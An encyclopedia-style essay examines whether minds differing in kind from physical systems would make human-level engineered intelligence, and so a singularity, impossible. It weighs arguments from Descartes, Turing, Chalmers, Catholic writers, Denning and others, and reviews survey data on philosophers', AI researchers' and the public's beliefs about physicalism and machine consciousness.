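# Would a fundamental difference between minds and physical systems make engineered intelligence impossible?

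## What the claim says and what it is meant to rule out

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become more intelligent than people and then design still more intelligent machines, leaving people far behind. Some people think this can never happen, partly because they believe minds are fundamentally unlike other physical things, so engineers cannot deal with them as they do with engines or computer chips. If they are right, nobody will ever build a machine with the intelligence of a person, and the process cannot begin. The view has no settled name, but "the difference claim" is a convenient one.

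The news site Mind Matters (2020) used a version of the claim against Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and director of engineering at Google, who had told a 2019 conference that people would merge with their computers by 2045. The site replied that many such predictions fail because the changes they require are "of nature, not of scale", and changes of nature sometimes prove impossible. The word "sometimes" leaves readers to work out which changes of nature are impossible.

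### Good's argument and Chalmers's three steps

The difference claim is meant to rule out an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations sometimes drop this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* keeps it.

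Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched a route to an intelligence explosion. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage on top of that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but if it did, the explosion would have to come from specially bred men and women. He also considered that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as firms and countries can be too large. The claim that a fundamental difference between minds and physical systems rules out engineered intelligence would put the ceiling lower, for a reason unrelated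 to size.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers laid out the argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose which premise to reject.

1. There will be AI, meaning artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human (soon after, absent defeaters).
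3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse (soon after, absent defeaters).

The conclusion is that there will be superintelligence before too long unless there are defeaters. A "defeater" is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try.

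Chalmers supports the first premise with arguments from brain emulation and from evolution. For the second, he relies on the idea of an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make it produce greater intelligence. Someone with a learning algorithm that reaches human level, by contrast, can probably refine it or train it for longer.

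The third premise makes Good's reasoning explicit. Call the first AI+ system AI₁, and let δ be the margin by which it exceeds its creator in intelligence. If every system AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, enough repetitions produce superintelligence. This assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He uses "singularity" for this repeated process, whether or not speed or intelligence goes to infinity. Other writers use the word more loosely, including Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularized it.

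The difference claim is an objection to the first premise. The other two premises describe what would follow if human-level AI existed, so someone who thinks minds cannot be engineered can accept both and still deny that such AI will ever exist. Chalmers calls this perhaps the most important form of resistance remaining after he has dealt with the better-known objections to AI. He finds little evidence for it but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

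Blocking the first premise rules out the main route to an intelligence explosion, though perhaps not every route. Chalmers points out that people might enhance their own brains with drugs, genetic changes or implants, and that enhanced people might find further enhancements. He also notes that the starting point need not be human-level intelligence. If programming ability is self-amplifying, so that better programmers can create still better ones, an explosion in that ability could begin without anyone having built a machine that matches the human mind in general, and it would also increase any abilities correlated with it. To rule all of this out, the difference claim has to cover particular abilities as well as the mind as a whole.

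### A difference in kind and a resistance to engineering

The difference claim is that minds differ in kind from all other physical things and that engineering therefore cannot produce what minds do. A person can accept either statement without the other. Only the second would stop a singularity, so the question is whether it follows from the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* defines physicalism as the thesis that everything is physical or supervenes on the physical. The mind supervenes on the physical if no mental fact could have been different unless some physical fact had been different too. Physicalists therefore reject any deep difference in kind between minds and physical systems, although they may still doubt that people will ever build a mind.

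The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) describes dualism as the theory that mind and body are in some fundamental sense different kinds of things. The theory comes in several forms, which have very different consequences for an engineer. Property dualism holds that mental phenomena are non-physical properties of physical things (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dualism and Mind*). On this view, the painfulness of a pain is a feature of the brain in addition to its chemistry, and it doesn't require a separate soul. Some property dualists, called epiphenomenalists, add that these features have no effect on the body. If they are right, physical causes alone account for everything a person says and does. A machine might then reproduce all of it, but whether the machine felt anything would remain an open question.

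Interactionist dualism is the view that mind and body act on each other, so that something non-physical changes what the brain does and hence how the person behaves. The usual objection appeals to causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Interactionists normally have to deny that principle. This is the form of dualism that Chalmers associates with resistance to his first premise, but he thinks that rejecting the premise would take a further argument, because people might find a way to emulate the non-physical processes or create them artificially.

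Resistance can also occur where nobody suspects a difference in kind. Turbulent fluid is entirely physical, but *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report on what copying a brain in software would require, uses it as an example of a system whose large-scale behaviour nobody can predict without also simulating the small scale.

### What counts as engineering

An engineering approach means building a system by modelling, assembling, testing and improving it. Engineers often start with a theory. Bridge designers, for example, know how steel and concrete behave under load, so they can calculate the stresses before construction and explain afterwards why the bridge stands. To train a neural network, engineers instead connect many simple units, feed the network examples, and let a learning procedure gradually adjust the strengths of the connections until the outputs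 are right. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and its makers may be unable to state them.

In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and that the machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Three years earlier he had compared training such a machine to training a baby, by demonstration and reinforcement. He remarked in a note that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

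The AI researcher Igor Aleksander set a stricter requirement. He objected to Chalmers that designing a system of greater than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a route unlike the human one, and that someone might copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory later. Chalmers's position seems stronger. Trained networks already do things that their makers cannot fully explain, so "nobody understands the mind" is too weak a premise. The argument needs a premise that rules out training, selection and copying as well as design from theory.

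Chalmers uses "mechanical system" to mean a system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. A car engine is one, and as far as biologists can tell, so is a liver. A mechanical system need not have gears or be a digital computer.

"Computable" is narrower. Something is computable if it can be worked out by a step-by-step procedure with a finite number of exact instructions. The standard model is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a fixed table of rules. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every such procedure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that writers on the mind often misunderstand it. Because the thesis is about procedures, it does not by itself establish that everything a brain does is computable, and Sandberg and Bostrom list the computability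 of brain activity among their assumptions. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain is mechanical but not computable. Chalmers argues that this would not rule out engineered intelligence, because nothing in the singularity idea requires the artificial system to be a computer. Its builders could use whatever processes the brain uses.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation, which also copies a system's internal workings, from simulation, which reproduces only its outward results. In their strict definition, a system's state x changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the system produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if its internal rule is also the same as f, apart from a relabelling of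 the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences would grow and no model would follow one brain's exact path for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the distinction with a diary. A large language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Emulation in this sense is still a goal. Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of 2025, no method could record individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

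However, a machine may be intelligent without emulating anybody, at least in the behavioural sense of intelligence, which considers only a system's outputs. In 1950, Alan Turing treated thinking as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter the way a human would. Good likewise observed that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. Chalmers uses the behavioural sense in his argument, reasoning that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. This choice makes the difference claim harder to defend, because showing that machines lack inner experience does not show that there is anything they cannot do.

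### "Cannot", "not soon" and "should not"

When people object to the singularity because minds differ fundamentally from physical systems, they are claiming that engineered intelligence is impossible. This claim is easy to confuse with weaker ones, and most doubts about the singularity are much weaker. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make an equally strong claim when they argue that it is mathematically impossible for machines to emulate the human mind.

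Many objections are about dates. Good guessed 1978 in his earlier paper and 2000 in the later one, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021. Missed dates are good evidence that forecasters are overconfident, but they do little to show that what they forecast is impossible. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at more than half, and by "before long" he means within centuries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, does not pretend to know of a barrier the way he thinks Penrose or the philosopher John Searle do. He objects that an argument resting on the absence of counterarguments gets weaker the further into the future it reaches. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who accepts only parts of the singularity idea, goes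 further and grants that nothing in the universe or in our minds appears to prevent a machine as smart as us.

The objection that we should not build engineered intelligence is also separate. Chalmers counts it as a defeater if people decide that a singularity would be a disaster and stop the research. They would have no reason to prevent a singularity if they believed it was impossible.

The physicist Michael Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* helps show how strong the claim of impossibility is. Let A be human-level machine intelligence within a hundred years, B the rapid self-improvement of those machines, and C the resulting transformation of the world. Since C requires B and B requires A, the probability of a singularity is p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A). Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put p(A) and p(B|A) anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and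 p(C|B) from 0.2 to 0.9, which gives a p(C) between 0.2 percent and just over 70 percent. These ranges are judgement calls, as several of his readers said. If the difference claim holds, p(A) is zero, and so is p(C). Nielsen wrote that he would struggle to take even a p(A) of 0.01 seriously, because so low a figure would require a deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with computers, and he did not believe anyone had one.

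## How the claim is usually stated

People who think that engineers can never build a mind disagree about what makes minds special. Some point to the soul, others to feeling, understanding or creativity. Still others think that only a living creature with a body can have a mind, or that the brain is too complicated to copy. They often don't make clear whether they are saying that minds differ in kind from physical systems, predicting that engineers will fail, or both.

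### The soul, the intellect and the grasp of meaning

René Descartes gave an early and unusually specific version of the claim in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagined machines that looked like people and imitated them as closely as possible, and he proposed two tests for telling them from real people. The first test is conversation. Descartes could imagine a machine that spoke words, and even one that cried out in pain when touched in a certain place, but not one that arranged its words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. The second test is versatility. He thought a machine might do some things better than any person but would fail at others, which would reveal that it was acting from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

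Descartes explained the versatility test by calling reason a universal instrument, which people can use in any situation. A machine's parts, he thought, need a particular arrangement for each particular action, and no machine could hold enough arrangements for everything that happens in life. He concluded that the rational soul cannot come from matter and that God must create it. Descartes thus makes the full difference claim, since he asserts both a difference in kind and a limit on what engineers can build, and he also says what the machine would get wrong. His weak point is the assumption that each new action needs a new arrangement of parts. That was roughly true of the mechanical figures of his day, but a modern computer can run many different programs on the same hardware.

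Alan Turing described a shorter religious version in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he answered nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. According to the theological objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think. This version also claims both that minds differ in kind from physical systems and that they can't be engineered. Turing pointed out that it includes no reason to believe God would never give a machine a soul. Unlike Descartes, people who make this objection don't name a task at which a machine without a soul would fail.

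Recent Catholic statements concede much more about the tasks machines can perform. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence, asserts a difference in kind between the two but places few limits on AI's performance. It holds that a person transcends the material world through the soul, although the mind does not normally know anything without the body. It says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". Thinking, in this sense, involves the whole person and includes an intuitive grasp of the truth that comes before any step-by-step reasoning. The note objects to judging intelligence only by a system's responses, but it accepts that AI can already outdo people in many fields and calls its capacities "seemingly limitless".

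They also insist on the difference for a moral reason. They worry that people who equate human intelligence with AI may come to value one another by the work they can do. That worry would remain, and perhaps grow, if machines could do all the work. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, is similarly concerned that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. Neither concern implies that engineers will fail to build intelligent machines.

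In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Edward Feser (2026), a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, takes intelligence to be the linked capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill in mathematics, language and science follows from intelligence but is not its essence, so displaying that skill does not prove that a machine is intelligent. He argues that AI can only mimic intelligence because its algorithms respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings, a distinction he borrows from John Searle. He compares AI to stage magic, which may become ever more convincing but uses the wrong type of methods to produce real magic.

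Feser does suggest one effect on behaviour. The letters "love" usually express the concept of love, but not always, and he thinks that when programs miss such nuances, it shows they don't understand their own sentences. But he allows that more data or better algorithms might fix these errors, giving "a more convincing simulation". A commenter on the essay asked whether there was any specific behaviour that computers would never manage because it requires intelligence. Another replied that Feser's point doesn't depend on whether the simulation could be perfect. If that is right, his argument doesn't rule out a singularity, because a sufficiently good simulation of an AI designer would produce working designs.

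Eric Sammons, in the Catholic publication Crisis Magazine, sometimes argues that AI differs in kind from human intelligence and sometimes that it lacks certain abilities. After President Trump proposed renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", Sammons (2026), in *No, It’s Not “Super Intelligence”*, objected that AI is "categorically different from human intelligence" and only simulates it. Two months earlier, Sammons (2026), in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, had compared AI to a man who dribbles a basketball better than anyone else but cannot shoot, pass or defend. He accepted that an AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had stumped experts for almost a century, but he thought such feats covered only a "thin slice" of intelligence. The comparison describes a lack of breadth, and a player who can only dribble may still learn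 to shoot. To make it an argument for a fundamental difference, Sammons would need to identify a part of intelligence that no further engineering could add.

Catholic Culture's *Human reality remains* is harder to classify. Its central claim is that AI "cannot substitute for human intelligence", however many resources go into training it. This could mean that AI will always fail at some tasks, or that it should not replace people even where it succeeds.

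### From "cannot feel" to "cannot do"

To state the objection from consciousness, Turing quoted a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. This condition concerns why the machine writes, so a machine could write better sonnets than any poet and still not meet it.

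Some people believe that minds differ fundamentally from physical systems but don't think this limits what AI can do. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the programmer Manton Reece (2026) wrote in *Reaching AGI* that AI could never be conscious because nobody can create consciousness or "a soul" from computation. In the same paragraph he wrote that "AI will be smarter than us", and he reported that within a year AI had gone from helping him code to writing better code than he could. Reece could also believe in a singularity without contradicting himself.

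Others treat the absence of feeling as a limit on ability, and Turing's paper shows how easily this happens. Under the heading "various disabilities", he discussed people who grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly, and doing something really new. Enjoying strawberries requires feeling, but an observer can check, at least in part, whether a machine learns from experience or uses words properly. Because all of these examples fit into the sentence "a machine can never do X", people may take a good reason for believing one such claim as a reason for believing the rest. Turing thought most of these beliefs came from generalising about the machines people had already seen, which in 1950 were built for narrow purposes.

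The theologian Randall Smith writes in Catholic World Report's *AI Humans and the Real Limits of Machines* (2026) that AI has no emotions, "so AI will not be able to understand beings who do". Understanding people can mean sharing their feelings, or it can mean knowing what they feel and why, and what they will probably do next. A machine without emotions cannot share people's feelings, but it might still explain and predict them. To rule this out, Smith would have to add that only something with emotions can work out how an emotional being will behave.

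Arguments of this type usually run as follows:

1. People do X with the help of feeling.
2. Machines do not feel.
3. Therefore machines cannot do X.

The conclusion follows only if there is no other way to do X. People can smell that milk has gone off, for example, but a chemical sensor can detect the same change without any sensation of smell. The Vatican note mostly separates experience from ability. It denies that any AI application "can genuinely experience empathy", but accepts that AI can simulate empathetic responses.

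Erik Larson, a computer scientist who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same distinction but does not apply it consistently. In a 2024 interview reported in Mind Matters' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won’t Happen*, he accused people who worry about superintelligence of assuming that anything smart enough becomes alive. He pointed out that a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but has no feelings about how people treat it. This is a fair reply to anyone who makes that assumption, but it also shows that a machine can excel at something without feeling anything. Larson also said he would "bet the farm" that machines will not come to life or acquire any motivation. Yet a system that designs its own successor may need no more motivation than Good's homing missiles have.

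### Creativity and non-computable abilities

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing included this among the nine objections he considered, and people still often use it to argue that machines cannot be creative. This implies that creativity cannot be engineered, but not that minds differ in kind from other physical things. The weakness is the assumption that people must know how to produce a result before their machine can. That was reasonable for an engine that followed instructions punched on cards, but it does not fit a network that learns from examples.

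Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University, makes a broader claim in *Non-Computable You: What You Do That Artificial Intelligence Never Will* (2022). He argues that creativity, understanding and sentience, among other abilities, are non-computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure can produce them. If so, minds differ in kind from computers and programmers will never reproduce what minds do, so Marks asserts both parts of the difference claim. Mathematicians can prove that some exactly defined problems are non-computable, but nobody has defined creativity or understanding exactly enough for such a proof. A proof would also apply only to computers, so it would not rule out engineering intelligence in some other kind of system.

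In *Programmer*, an excerpt from the 2023 book *Minding the Brain*, the programmer Winston Ewert tries to show that people cannot engineer an intelligence equal to their own. He starts from the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. No procedure can solve this in every case. Ewert calls a procedure that gets some cases right a partial halting detector, and he argues that people can obtain an accurate one only by using a more powerful one. It would follow that people can build only machines weaker than themselves, and that an AI system cannot build a slightly more intelligent system. He concludes that "the singularity will not occur" and that the human mind must ultimately come from an intelligence that does not compute.

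Ewert's argument is more ambitious than most because it would block all three of Chalmers's steps, not just the first. But he has to treat the ability to detect halting as a measure of general intelligence and assume that a system can get this ability only from a more capable builder. A system can also learn from the world, for example by running many programs and looking for patterns in which ones stop. Ewert's conclusion about the origin of the mind also requires that evolution could not have produced a good halting detector by trial and error, which a biologist would dispute.

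The last objection Turing considered, extrasensory perception, at least implies a measurable difference in what people can do, not just in their inner lives. Turing believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. He imagined an interrogator who asks a telepathic person and a computer to name the suits of 400 hidden playing cards. The person gets 130 right, while the computer, which can only guess, gets perhaps 104. The objection still needs a reason why no machine could have the same power or benefit from it. Turing wondered whether the interrogator's psychic powers might influence the computer's random number generator and improve its guesses. He suggested putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

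### Living bodies and tacit knowledge

Some philosophers think that only a living thing can have a mind. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with the philosopher Tim Crane, Alex Arnold (2026) summarises Crane as holding that having a mind requires being an organism with a point of view. Hundreds of thousands of people may be sending prompts to the same AI model at once, so it is hard to see how the model could have a single point of view. This is a reason to doubt that the model has a mind, but it does not limit the quality of its answers.

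The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2026), in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, argues that the difference lies in how people interact. When people talk, she says, they make themselves intelligible to each other by responding to whatever comes up in a world they share. She argues that this relies on "incomputable capacities" that cannot be preserved in digital input. Suchman first studied the problem in the 1980s and thinks the important differences between people and machines have persisted despite the changes in technology since. She says she does not mean to diminish what computational systems can do, and computers already chat in the ordinary sense, so her title seems to use "chat" in a more demanding sense, in which producing apt replies for an hour would not be enough. If she means that computers' replies will always be worse in some way people could notice, she needs to explain what would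 go wrong.

The computer scientist Peter Denning thinks Turing set AI on the wrong path by assuming that intelligence can exist without a body and can therefore emerge in software, according to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Taylor & Francis' announcement of his 2026 book, *Turing's Mistake*. In the book, Denning argues that AI has ignored tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. In its description of the book, the publisher calls this knowledge essential for human intelligence and says it "can never be known by machines".

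The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *ШІ ніколи не стане людиною* (2026) lists five areas where Denning finds such knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings, practical skill, and culture. A great violinist, for example, cannot tell a pupil in words what playing well feels like. For common sense, Denning cites Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down the facts that everybody knows. Forty years of work produced 25 million entries but did not make expert systems intelligent.

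Denning claims that minds differ in kind from physical systems and that they resist engineering. He also needs the premise that a machine can acquire only knowledge that somebody can state. Cyc is good evidence that writing down common sense does not work, but it is weak evidence about what machines can learn by training. Denning also appears to undermine the premise himself. InternetUA reports that he expects networks of AI agents to form their own tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to read. If so, machines can have knowledge that nobody can put into words, and what they lack is the knowledge that comes from living as a human being. That lack may well make them alien and hard to direct, as Denning fears, but an intelligence explosion does not require them to know, for example, how it feels to play the violin.

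Smith makes the same leap in Catholic World Report. Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, he argues that experts can rarely reduce their skill to rules, and he infers that "it will be impossible to input this kind of expertise into machines". The inference works for a machine that needs someone to enter the rules. He also suggests that a machine's simulated expertise can convince only people who lack that expertise. His example is the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, where readers suspected that AI had written several of the winning regional stories. If they were right, the stories had satisfied the judges, so they are a poor example of a limit on what machines can do.

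Turing noticed a logical gap in an earlier argument about rules. According to this argument, people would be no better than machines if each person lived by a definite set of rules, but there are no such rules, so people cannot be machines. The conclusion does not follow, because something could be a machine without living by rules of that kind. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, which people can know and follow, from laws of behaviour, which apply to a person's body whether or not anyone knows them. Failing to find a complete set of rules of conduct does not show that there are no laws of behaviour.

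Larson's remarks on the singularity have a similar gap. He says that if a person is "just a complicated machine", it stands to reason that somebody will eventually build a more complicated one. He suggests that without that premise, people can have a healthier discussion of human culture. Mind Matters summarises his view under the heading that the singularity depends on a machine model of the mind. But in Larson's conditional, the machine model only supports the prediction, so rejecting the model removes one reason to expect a singularity and leaves open whether there are others. To rule a singularity out, he would need the stronger premise that engineers can match human abilities only if people are machines. He also moves from "we're not machines" to "we're not computers" as if they meant the same thing.

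Part of the confusion comes from what critics think their opponents believe. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of Larson's book, traces AI research to the idea that people can rigorously codify every aspect of intelligence and have machines reproduce it. But someone can doubt that intelligence can be fully codified and still believe that machines could reproduce it. First Things' *AI Doesn’t Know What It’s Doing* describes artificial general intelligence as "similar in kind" to human intelligence but superior to it. Some enthusiasts do expect that, but proving that machine and human intelligence differ in kind would not show that machines cannot outperform people.

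### Impossible, or only very difficult?

People who appeal to complexity often don't claim that minds are a special kind of thing. They argue that even an entirely physical brain could be too intricate for anyone to model. Landgrebe and Smith call modeling it mathematically impossible, but William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that it is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques. The argument also leaves unstated why engineers would have to model the brain to build an intelligent system.

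Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, provide a useful way to separate practical difficulty from impossibility. They examine fourteen objections to the idea that a digital machine could be conscious, and they distinguish three degrees of force:

- **Degree 1:** Consciousness depends on something other than computation, or on something in addition to it, but a digital machine might still have what it takes.
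- **Degree 2:** Building the right structure in a digital machine would be very difficult in practice.
- **Degree 3:** Building the right structure in a digital machine is impossible.

Campero and colleagues also sort the objections by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, the algorithm that connects them, or the physical material that runs the algorithm. Their subject is consciousness, but the sorting helps with intelligence too. Only three of the fourteen objections concern inputs and outputs: that consciousness requires a non-computable ability, that no digital system can approximate the way a creature and its environment continually affect each other, and that the necessary computation is too complex to carry out in practice. The other eleven include the ideas that consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields, on analog processing or on the self-organisation of living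 things. Someone who accepts one of these eleven can still expect a digital machine to match everything a person says and does.

Marks and Ewert make degree 3 claims about what machines can do. Descartes is more cautious than he first appears. He calls a machine that passes the versatility test "morally impossible", which in the seventeenth century meant too unlikely to take seriously. His reason is the number of parts it would need, which in modern terms is closer to a practical difficulty. The Vatican says in one paragraph that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves room for later progress, but in another it denies, without any such qualification, that AI can experience empathy.

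Many people argue only that current AI systems are missing something. Campero and colleagues point out that this argument can lead to opposite conclusions. A person who concludes that every future digital system will have similar limitations is making a degree 2 objection. A person who thinks researchers need a different kind of program has no objection to engineered intelligence, and may even be suggesting how to build it. Either person could make Sammons's forecast that artificial general intelligence "isn't happening any time soon, if ever."

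## What surveys and experiments show about who believes it

Researchers rarely ask people whether a fundamental difference between minds and physical systems makes engineered intelligence impossible. They usually ask whether the mind is physical or whether a machine could ever be conscious, and only occasionally whether a machine without feelings could do a particular job. The answers show how common each belief is, but not whether it is true. When researchers ask the same people several questions, the answers also show whether people who hold one belief tend to hold the others.

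### Philosophers

The best figures on philosophers come from two surveys run by David Bourget and David Chalmers. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports that, of 931 philosophers surveyed at 99 leading departments in 2009, 56.5 percent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 27.1 percent towards non-physicalism, while the rest gave some other answer or none. In late 2020 Bourget and Chalmers put the same question, "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?", to a wider group. Of the 1,733 who answered it, 52 percent favoured physicalism and 32 percent non-physicalism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. At departments comparable to those of 2009, with answers counted the same way, 57.4 percent favoured physicalism, so the lower overall figure does not show a decline in support.

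Between a quarter and a third of these philosophers deny that the mind is physical, but not all of them think minds are unlike everything else. When the 2020 survey asked about consciousness, 22 percent of the 1,020 who answered favoured dualism and nearly 8 percent favoured panpsychism, roughly the view that even basic matter has some form of consciousness. Panpsychists reject ordinary physicalism but think minds have more in common with other things than most people suppose. The survey did not separately count interactionist dualists, who have the most obvious reason to expect engineers to fail. A dualist can still expect human-level AI, as Chalmers does.

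In the 2020 survey, 1,092 philosophers also answered a question about which groups have at least some conscious members. For future AI systems, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards including them and 27 percent rejected the idea or leaned against it. Slightly fewer, 35 percent, thought flies were conscious. For the AI systems of the time, 3 percent were in favour and 82 percent against. The philosophers answered two years before the release of ChatGPT, so their views may have changed since.

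Non-physicalism tends to come with certain other beliefs. In PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* for 2009, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, non-physicalism about the mind had a correlation of 0.39 with libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism. Physicalism had the same correlation with atheism. Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers’ Views?* describes a later survey of philosophers that found a similar cluster, which also included the belief that "zombies" (beings physically identical to people but without consciousness) are possible. The survey found no significant link between philosophers' views and their age, gender or income, or whether they meditate. People who reject physicalism therefore often do so as part of a wider outlook, and evidence about computers alone may do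 little to change their minds.

### AI researchers and specialists in digital minds

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked how likely it is that AI will never have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. They also asked some of each group how likely such AI was to exist by particular dates. The table gives the median answers.

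| Probability that AI... | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| has subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| will have it by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will have it by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never have it | 10% | 25% |

The mean probability of "never" was 29 percent for the researchers and 37 percent for the public, much higher than the median in both groups. A minority in each group must therefore have thought "never" very likely. But the question was about experience, not human-level ability, so someone with Manton Reece's views could put "never" at 100 percent and still expect a singularity.

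Specialists are more confident that conscious machines are possible. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and researchers who study digital minds. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, including brain simulations as well as AI. The median respondent put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 percent, and the most common answer was 100 percent.

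Many participants thought that experience depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Some gave a gradual replacement argument. They argued that if someone replaced a brain's parts one at a time with artificial parts that did the same work, the person would go on thinking and acting as before, so it would be odd if experience faded during the process. Sceptics replied that experience might need living tissue, or that a theory nobody has thought of yet might rule out digital minds.

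The median probability that anyone will ever create a digital mind was lower, at 73 percent. Participants mentioned difficulty as one reason, but also catastrophes, regulation and a deliberate decision not to build one. Much of the doubt was therefore about whether people will build digital minds even if it is possible.

These 67 people do not represent experts in general. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find such minds plausible or important. Their results support the warning, since the digital minds researchers gave a median probability of about 50 percent that digital minds will exist by 2040, compared with 15 percent among the professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. The 90 percent figure is good evidence that people who work on the subject rarely consider digital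 minds impossible, but poor evidence of what neuroscientists or computer scientists at large believe.

### The public

People outside these professions are divided about whether consciousness is physical. In the survey reported in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), participants rated the same statements about consciousness and digestion, covering whether each consists of physical material, whether physical material is necessary and sufficient for it, and whether it interacts with the physical world. Digestion was a useful check on the wording, which would probably have been at fault if people had denied that even digestion is physical. They generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. People who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to give non-physicalist answers.

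Many people also believe that the mind differs from the brain but cannot exist without it. In *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs* (2013), this was the most popular view and the least popular was that mind and brain are fundamentally the same physical thing, with dualism in between. About half of the participants were students or had been to university, and 38 percent belonged to no religious denomination, so dualism may be more common in the general population. The most popular view includes a difference in kind but gives no particular reason to think engineered intelligence is impossible. If a mind depends on a brain, building the right sort of brain might be enough to produce one.

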